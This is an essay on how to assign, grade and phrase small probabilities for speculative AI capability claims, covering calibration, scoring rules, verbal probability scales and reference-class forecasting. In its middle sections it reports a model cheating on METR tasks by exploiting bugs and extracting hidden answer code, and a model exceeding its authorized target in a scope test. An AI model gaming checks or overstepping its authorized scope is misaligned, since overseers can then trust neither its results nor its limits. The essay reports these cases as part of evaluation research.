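# Small probabilities for speculative AI capabilities: how to assign them, check them and decide when they matter

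## What does it mean to say that an AI capability has a two percent chance of being real?

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can do a given task, or that some system will be able to do it by a given date. Developers make such claims when they announce models, and officials rely on them when they plan. Many can be settled by testing within days. Others stay unresolved for a long time because outsiders have no access to the system or the date is years away, and anyone who has to act in the meantime needs a way to express how likely the claim is to be true. For more speculative claims, that probability will often be below ten percent. This is too low to plan on the claim being true, but the possibility can still need attention if the consequences would be serious.

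Most methods for handling such probabilities are older than modern AI. Philosophers worked out what a probability could mean for an event that nobody can repeat, and meteorologists developed ways to score probabilities against outcomes. More recently, researchers running forecasting tournaments have asked specialists and superforecasters about AI. The superforecasters were chosen for their record of accurate short-range forecasts.

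A two percent chance that a capability is real describes how strongly somebody believes the claim, given what they know. The fact itself is already settled, because a finished model either can do a specified task at a specified rate of success or it cannot.

### Degree of belief and calibration

Augustus De Morgan proposed this reading of probability in 1847, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it into a theory in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. De Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives a capability a two percent chance of being real therefore considers two cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

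Real bets are a poor measure of belief. People may refuse to bet, or ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. Some prizes also become worthless if the bet wins. During the solar eclipse of 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Later authors therefore ask only what price a person considers fair, whether or not money changes hands.

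This approach is attractive because it covers events without precedent. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon put the chance of survival at 70% when there were no earlier operations to count. People judging a new AI capability are often in the same position. The weakness is that a person can hold absurd beliefs and still obey every rule of probability, so something has to connect the beliefs to the world. Ramsey suggested judging the habit behind a belief. If a person always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree of belief for them to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

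Calibration applies the same thought to forecasters by comparing their stated probabilities with how often the events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. Of the claims he puts at two percent, about one in fifty should turn out true. Dawid points out that this check doesn't require anyone to know the "true" probability of a single event, which may not even be meaningful. One two-percent claim that comes true therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, though a long list of them might.

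Checking a forecaster's small probabilities takes a long list of claims. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of twenty unrelated claims, but claims of that kind come true 5% of the time. There is still about a 36% chance that none of the twenty comes true, and the forecaster's estimates would then look accurate. With a hundred claims, that chance falls to about 0.6%. The need for so many claims is one reason there are few tests of how well people estimate small probabilities.

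Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reproduces instructions to look for comparable events first and base the initial estimate on their frequency. Choosing these comparable events, known as the reference class, is hard for new technology. But a forecaster who never moves off the base rate is of limited use, even if well calibrated. Dawid notes that someone who gave the long-run frequency of rain as every day's forecast would be well calibrated. The instructions therefore also call for resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to those that do not.

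A poorly calibrated forecast can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. In an illustrative case, five of a hundred capability claims turn out to be true. One forecaster gives every claim 5%, which is perfect calibration. Another gives 40% to the five true claims and 2% to the ninety-five false ones. Her calibration is poor, since all of her 40% claims came true and none of her 2% claims did, but her list is more useful for deciding which claims to prepare for. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credit the general point to a 1998 paper by Joyce.

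### Ability now, arrival by a date, and harm

Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model can complete, without human help, a research project that takes a skilled person three months. Before anyone can assign a probability to this claim, they need to know what would make it true.

The announcement counts as true if the model, as it stood that day, would pass the following test. People outside the company choose ten projects with no published solution, each of which would take a skilled researcher about three months. The model receives the same question, data and computing budget as the researcher would, and nobody corrects or redirects it until it hands in its results. Reviewers who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work accept at least five of the ten as sound and complete. The numbers ten and five are arbitrary, but changing either would change the claim and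 therefore its probability.

This model either can or can't do the work now, even if nobody outside the company knows which. The probability that it can changes only with new evidence, not just because time passes.

Whether any developer's system will pass the test by the end of a given year is a separate question. The probability of that cannot be lower than the probability that the announced model can already pass, and it may be much higher. It also depends on the length of the window. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a simple check in a prompt for AI forecasting agents: a forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance within twelve months might give it about 10% within three months. A person can consistently doubt the announcement and expect the capability within five years.

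The capability can cause harm only if it exists, somebody misuses it or loses control of it, and the available defences fail. The probability of harm by that route is the probability that the capability exists multiplied by the probability of harm if it does, and the second factor can be very small.

People can nearly agree on the chance of an AI capability and still disagree widely about the chance that AI causes harm. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one of the institute's studies. Its 22 participants included some who were sceptical of AI risk and some who were concerned about it. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI systems would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of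 economically relevant domains. But the sceptics gave a 0.1% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and the concerned group gave 25%, a 250-fold difference. Part of the disagreement was about timing, since the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%.

The sceptics also gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that the best models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying the 1% chance of the finding by the 1% risk that would follow it gives a 0.01% chance, or one in ten thousand, that both happen. The finding would alarm even these sceptics, but they would still expect no catastrophe.

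*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs) reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That fivefold increase is serious, but the experts still thought such an epidemic very unlikely in any one year when they took the capabilities as given, and the baseline risk of 0.3% should not be attributed to the capabilities. In later work, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which LLMs raised people's laboratory performance fivefold, and they associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak. These figures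 are all judgements rather than observed frequencies, but they show that people who think carefully about the subject treat capability and harm as separate quantities.

### The bottom of the scale

On a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, 5% and 0.5% look almost the same. The difference is easier to see in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, 2% is 1 to 49, and 0.5% is 1 to 199.

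The difference between a 5% chance and a 0.5% chance can change a decision. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a capability would cause a company $1 billion in damage (an illustrative figure), a 5% chance means an expected loss of $50 million and a 0.5% chance means $5 million. A $20 million precaution that prevents the damage is worth buying at 5% but not at 0.5%. Raising the probability from 50% to 54.5% adds the same $45 million to the expected loss as raising it from 0.5% to 5%, but it doesn't change the decision because the precaution is already worth buying at 50%.

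Karger made a similar observation about FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which domain experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at about 0.3%. That is a tenfold difference in any calculation of expected damage. He added that percentage points are a better measure of the difference when a policy aims to keep risk below an absolute level, such as 5%.

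Rounding and answer formats can both seriously distort small probabilities. The forecasting instructions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* allow only numbers between 0.10 and 99.90 percent, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand cannot record that estimate.

### Grading a small probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against the outcome. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grade that would give weather forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they thought. Write f for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, with o equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

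(f − o)²

averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. Brier himself added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the result and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Both versions are in use, so a reader should check which one lies behind a published figure.

The penalty is squared so that the forecaster does best by reporting her real belief. If she believes the probability is p and reports f, her expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This is smallest when f equals p, and any other answer raises it by (f − p)². Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains that a penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, anyone whose belief is below one half does best by answering zero, so a forecaster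 minimizing her expected penalty would report a two percent belief as zero.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty, it is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. It is also strictly proper, but it treats probabilities near zero very differently.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
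|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If the event does not happen, the forecaster who said 1% scores slightly better than the one who said 5% under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. If it does happen, the Brier penalty for saying 1% is only about 9% larger than for saying 5%, while the logarithmic penalty is more than 50% larger. Now suppose that such events occur 5% of the time. Over many forecasts, always answering 1% gives an average Brier penalty of 0.0491, compared with 0.0475 for always answering 5%, a difference that would be easy to miss. The average logarithmic penalties are 0.240 and 0.199.

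In *The problem with the Brier score*, Stephen Jewson shows that if an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400. He considers the zero a failure and 1 in 400 a reasonable attempt, and he thinks meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reach a milder conclusion in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), recommending logarithmic scoring for tournaments on extreme risks. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who calls something impossible can never recover if it happens, whereas under the Brier score she can.

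Critics consider the logarithmic score's infinite penalty excessive, but *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) argues that the score is good at exposing overconfident forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which compares the logarithmic and Brier scores for rare events, allows for using the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. This favours the logarithmic score for AI capabilities with large stakes, although it can make a forecaster's grade depend almost entirely on one surprise. If she gives 0.1% to each of a hundred claims and one comes true, that claim accounts for nearly 99% of her total penalty.

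A low average Brier score on a list of improbable events is weak evidence of skill unless it can be compared with another forecaster's score on the same list. Somebody who knew nothing about AI and answered 1% to every claim in the example above would score 0.049, because most of the events did not happen. Superforecasters average 0.086 on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy, after scores are adjusted for question difficulty.

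Some scholars object to both rules. They argue that underestimating a catastrophic risk is far worse than overestimating it, and that the grade should reflect this. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters should report what they believe, and that decision-makers should then account for the asymmetry. If policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, the remedy is to educate them rather than change the forecast.

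## What does a qualified claim say that an unqualified one leaves out?

People can grade a probability only if they agree on what would make the claim true, and many statements about AI systems leave that open. Suppose a security company announces that its new model can break into a well-defended company network. (The model and its numbers are invented.) The announcement names a system and a task but leaves out how often the model succeeds, what tools and help it gets, and how sure the company is.

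A qualified claim includes a scope and a strength, which an unqualified claim leaves out. The scope is which system the claim covers, on what task, with what help, under what conditions and at what success rate. The strength is how sure the speaker is that the claim is true, expressed in words or as a probability.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin included qualifiers in the model of argument he set out in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In this model, a person supports a claim with data, and a general rule, the warrant, justifies the step from the data to the claim. In Toulmin's example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, the warrant is that people born there are generally British subjects, and the claim is that Harry is, presumably, a British subject. The qualifier "presumably" shows how much support the warrant gives. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant would not hold,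 such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

The security company's argument has the same parts. Its evidence might be that the model got into eight of ten practice networks. Its warrant is that success on practice networks carries over to real ones. Possible rebuttals are that nobody was watching the practice networks for intruders, or that the model had seen their solutions during training. The bare announcement includes none of this, and a critic would usually most want to examine the unstated warrant.

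Toulmin's qualifier corresponds to strength, but a rebuttal can affect either strength or scope. If nobody was watching the practice networks, the company can keep its general claim but state it with less confidence, or it can restrict the claim to unmonitored networks. The restricted claim deserves a higher probability but is less relevant to a firm that monitors its network.

### How often is "can"?

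People say a model "can" do something whether it has succeeded once in many tries or succeeds nearly every time. Suppose an observer gives a 40% chance that the security company's model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, a 57% chance that its success rate is between one in a hundred and nine in ten, and a 3% chance that it is nine in ten or better. She should give the announcement a 60% chance of being true if "can" means at least one success per hundred attempts, but only 3% if it means at least nine in ten. Two people who give these different figures may therefore agree about how often the model succeeds.

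Which reading matters depends on who is using the model. An attacker who can easily try again needs only one success, and a model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. A firm that wants to use the model to test its clients' defences needs something close to the second reading.

Reported failure rates raise the same difficulty. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Without production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. Astra did so in 0% of cases. That zero is more reassuring if the test included many cases. A model that overstepped a fifth of the time would still have about an 11% chance of passing ten cases in a row, but it would almost never pass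 a hundred. The comparison also depends on whether Astra was tested without safeguards.

### One model with two scores

Astra also received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

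Most of the difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

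Both scores are correct. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all face the same interface, but a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's own features learns more from the 99.9%. Many people mistakenly mixed the two. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage did the same. Astra's score is about eight times Sol's when both use the Standard harness, but nearly thirteen times in the mixed comparison. Sol would probably also have scored higher under better conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes the effect of retaining a model's reasoning and condensing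 its conversations, with Sol as the example.

Even when the harness is stated, readers can easily mistake the 62.7% score for the chance that Astra solves a given game. The score depends on how many actions Astra needs as well as whether it finishes. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median among only the people who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

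A larger claim would be that Astra can learn any new task as efficiently as a person, which is how ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). To infer this from the 99.9%, a speaker needs a reason to think that success in these games carries over to the rest of the world. ARC Prize doesn't offer one. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

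### What counts as success

The rules for marking a test can matter even more than the equipment. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) obtained three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of software tasks. The estimates differ because the model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

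METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours. Counting them as legitimate successes gives more than 270 hours, well past the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. So "Sol can do tasks that take a person 70 hours" is probably false under one marking rule and true under another.

A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, since a program that merely passes the tests is no use to it. For someone worried about what the model might do to a computer system that blocks it, the exploits are evidence of ability. But the figure of over 270 hours doesn't measure that ability, because the tasks were not designed to test it. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a qualified claim should specify that wording too.

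### Who made the discovery?

How much help the AI had is the hardest part of a claim's scope to specify when people and AI systems work together. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The accompanying preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

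The division of labour is fairly clear from the published accounts. Anthropic's researchers chose the enzyme family and told the agents to look for interesting new examples. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents then worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

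Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the word "autonomous". He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding and that he had put drafts of it into his private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He suggests that information about it may have reached the model in training. He finds it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

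Outside scientists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the system received a broad direction and then had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called a real shift. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such tools as good at grunt work when experts direct them. Both can be right, because "the agents picked this pattern out of the data without anyone pointing to it" is a much narrower claim than "AI can make biological discoveries without human help". Mestre's first explanation, if correct, would undermine even the narrower claim.

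Anthropic mostly qualified its claims about the biology rather than the disputed claim about Claude's independence. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" and said that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". Those hedges are appropriate, since nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, but they don't help a reader decide how sure to be about Claude's independence.

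### Words for small probabilities

Most speakers express the strength of a claim in words, and readers understand the same words very differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked what that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the people who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

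Richards Heuer, also of the CIA, described an experiment on the same problem in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Twenty-three NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports were given sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, and assigned a percentage to each. They largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about most other expressions. Heuer illustrates the danger with an ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the embassy. The phrase fits both a one in a hundred chance and a one in four chance, so if he already believed either, the report leaves his opinion unchanged. He may do little in the first case and a great deal in the second.

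Kent's remedy was to give each expression of probability a numerical range. US intelligence agencies now have such a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own. The two scales differ most awkwardly for the lowest probabilities.

| Scale | Terms for low probabilities |
|---|---|
| Kent | "almost certainly not" 2–12%; "probably not" 20–40% |
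| US intelligence | "almost no chance" 1–5%; "very unlikely" 5–20%; "unlikely" 20–45% |
| IPCC | "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%; "extremely unlikely" 0–5%; "very unlikely" 0–10%; "unlikely" 0–33% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely". The climate scientist's "very unlikely" includes a 2% chance, which is too low for the analyst's use of the term. None of the scales has separate terms for one in a thousand and one in a million.

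AI developers often use such words without any scale. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's testing of the model, described the risk from misalignment (the model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "very low". The card for Opus 5.5 described it as "low". Anthropic therefore judged the risk to be higher for Opus 5.5, but the increase could be from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 2% to 8%, and these would warrant very different responses.

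### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both separate the likelihood of an event from experts' confidence in their judgement. In IPCC reports, confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good and how consistent the evidence is. A US intelligence directive forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

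A decision-maker can use a statement of confidence to judge how far a probability might still move and whether it is worth looking for more evidence. Two capability claims might each be given a 5% chance of being true, one because ten of two hundred earlier announcements of the same kind proved correct, the other because an engineer guessed 5%. The fair price of a bet is the same for both. But one more failed announcement would barely change the first estimate, while an afternoon of testing could move the second to 50% or nearly zero.

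In ordinary speech, people often confuse low confidence in the evidence with low probability. "We have low confidence that the model can do this" sounds like "it probably can't", although the speaker may only mean that the tests were poor. METR's report on Sol keeps the two separate. It gives a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours for its lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for its middle one, and says that none of its three estimates is a robust measurement. Despite this low confidence in its measurements, the report concludes from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks.

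"We cannot rule out that the model has this capability" describes the evidence without giving a probability. It is true whether the chance is 40% or 0.01%, so a reader who takes it to mean "probably" or "almost certainly not" is adding their own estimate. It is true of a model that nobody has tested, and often remains true after many failed attempts to elicit the capability. A laboratory can legitimately use the phrase to explain why it is applying stricter safeguards as a precaution.

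### Hedges that nothing could contradict

A speaker can also qualify a claim too much. "This model might transform drug discovery" stays true whether the model produces ten new medicines or none. Because the claim has no date and no definition of "transform", the speaker could respond even to complete failure by saying that the time had not yet come. The claim can't be proved wrong, so nobody can use it to judge whether to listen to the speaker next time.

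One outcome cannot prove either a "might" or a stated probability of 3% wrong. But a long record of stated probabilities can reveal poor calibration, which is impossible with any number of "mights".

A developer might also restrict a claim to tasks, settings and a scoring method of its own choosing, until the claim could hardly fail and would matter to almost nobody. Each condition in a qualified claim should be one that a user would meet in practice or that an outsider could reproduce.

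### What rounding costs

Verbal scales lose some of what a forecaster knows, because every probability in a range gets the same word. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives half her claims a 0.5% chance and the other half 9.5%, she could call them all "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. A reader who took the middle of the range for that term would treat each claim as 5% likely. Her average Brier penalty would then rise from 0.0455 to 0.0475, or about 4%, and her average logarithmic penalty would rise from 0.173 to 0.199, or about 15%.

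The loss can be larger in money than in either score. In the earlier example of a $20 million precaution against $1 billion in damage, a company that assigns 5% to every claim will always buy the precaution. Half of those purchases will be for claims that deserve 0.5%, where the precaution costs four times what it is worth.

Coarse categories are harmless if the forecaster can't tell a 0.5% claim from a 9.5% one, and people who prefer words often argue that she can't. They also object that a figure such as 3.7% implies a precision nobody has. That is a fair criticism of the decimal, but a rounded number with a separate statement of confidence avoids the problem and still shows the differences she can distinguish. Small probabilities should be rounded by ratio, for example to 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% or 10%, where each step is roughly three times the last. Rounding to the nearest five percentage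 points would turn 2% into zero.

### An announcement rewritten

The security company's announcement was that its model can break into a well-defended company network. A qualified version, still with invented numbers, might read:

> We put a 60% probability on the version of the model we released on 1 June gaining administrator control of a monitored copy of a mid-sized company's network in at least one attempt in a hundred. It would work alone, with standard security tools, no passwords and a limit of one day per attempt. We put a 3% probability on it succeeding in at least nine attempts out of ten. We have low confidence in both figures because they rest on ten trials against practice networks that nobody was monitoring.

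The qualified claim is far less striking than the original, but an outsider can check it. A few dozen attempts would usually settle the nine-in-ten claim, while the weaker claim would take more. If 300 attempts all failed, the 60% would have to fall a long way, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

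## Where does a first number come from when nothing like it has happened?

The security company based its figures on ten trials. The other developer claims that its model can complete a three-month research project, but a forecaster judging that claim has no trials to use, because outsiders can't use the model and no earlier system has passed the test. The forecaster can still get a first number by looking at past cases that resemble this one, counting failed attempts, extending a trend, or splitting the claim into steps that are easier to judge. All four methods can go badly wrong, so it helps to use more than one.

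### Choosing past cases

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. The insurer can define "similar" by city, age or type of car. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this choice changes the estimate by perhaps only 20%.

The choice of reference class matters much more for rare political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each of these classes has its own base rate, and there is no rule for choosing the right one.

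The usual remedy is to try several reference classes, compare their base rates and report the spread. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. For each class, Davidson estimated the chance that a project of that kind succeeds in its first year, then weighted the estimates by how relevant he thought each class was.

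He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but he had listed successes, so he tried to correct for the missing failures. His cautious estimate was 1 in 300 and his optimistic one 1 in 50. The best data were for notable mathematical conjectures, with about 1 in 170 unsolved ones being resolved each year, but he thought proving a theorem was the least like building AGI. The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a figure below 1 in 130.

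Davidson also checked the method against a reference class of the many revolutionary technologies that scientists are trying to build at once. If giving each of them the same chance as AGI implied several revolutions a decade, that chance would be too high. He concluded that the chance should be below 1 in 100, though he put little weight on the exact number.

He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Only the last of these has come true as people imagined it, and a sceptic could easily leave it out. When this method fails, it is usually because a forecaster has looked at only one class and chosen it to fit the answer she already had.

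### Counting failed attempts

A record of failure also contains information about the chance of success. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it rose on each of the past n days. He assumed that the chance of sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and he treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of another sunrise is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

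By Laplace's rule, something that has failed n times has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding at the next attempt. Davidson dated the start of AI research to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and counted 64 years without AGI. If each year counts as one attempt, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

Those figures are too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success at the first attempt. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if each attempt lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month.

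Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with a chance taken from reference classes. He called the result a semi-informative prior, a prior being a probability held before considering some further evidence. If the chance at the first attempt is 1/N, then after n failures the chance at the next attempt is 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

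The derivation starts with the chance that the next attempt fails, which is (N − 1 + n)/(N + n). If it does, the chance that the one after also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance that all m attempts fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of at least one success is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

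The formula can also be used in reverse to find N from a base rate. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposed that a quarter of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years of effort. The chance at the first attempt is then 1 in 61, since 20/(60 + 20) is one quarter.

Past failures lower the estimate less than people tend to expect. Sixty-four failures reduce a yearly chance of 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, a fall of less than a fifth. Someone who thought a goal would probably take centuries should not be much surprised by a few decades without success. The forecast therefore depends most on the first-trial chance. The values Davidson considered defensible at all, from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, give a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 0.5% and 12%.

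The starting date has a large effect under Laplace's rule. Counting from 1800 gives 7%, while counting from 2000 gives 43%. If the first-trial chance is set at 1 in 300 instead, the same two dates give 3.0% and 4.8%.

What counts as an attempt makes a larger difference. Davidson also tried counting each percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as an attempt. Both were growing quickly, so an unusually large share of all attempts would fall in the following sixteen years. His results for AGI by 2036 were:

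| What counts as an attempt | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Some figures in the last row also give half the weight to a later starting date. After weighting the approaches and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

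Davidson made that forecast from the position of someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He deliberately left out how capable the AI systems of his day were and how fast they were improving. The forecast is now out of date, and anyone using the method today has several more years of test results to add.

Critics object that AI research never had a clear "first trial" and that the chance of success has not been constant. Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of his original estimates. A more serious problem for capability claims is that the method is insensitive to small changes in the goal. It would use the same reference classes for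 a two-month research project and a four-month one, although the shorter one is probably easier.

### Extending a trend

A trend can distinguish between those two projects. If a quantity doubles every d months, it takes d × log₂(y/x) months to grow from x to y. Suppose the newest models have a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months (both figures are illustrative). Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is about five doublings away, so models would reach it in about 20 months. If the horizon doubled every six months, they would need about 30.

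This calculation assumes that whatever drove the growth, including spending on chips and the supply of researchers, will continue. It also assumes that success on long tasks can be measured the same way as success on short ones, and that the pattern will hold outside the range where it was observed.

A trend that fits the data well can be almost useless far outside it. The blogger titotal illustrates this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deaths per attack follow a power law, meaning that larger attacks are rarer by a predictable ratio. The pattern holds across three orders of magnitude. Extending it by another seven, to the whole human population, gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes human extinction in the next 50 years. But if the trend curved very slightly downwards,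 the chance would be at least a thousand times lower. The slope also varied a great deal during the 50 years.

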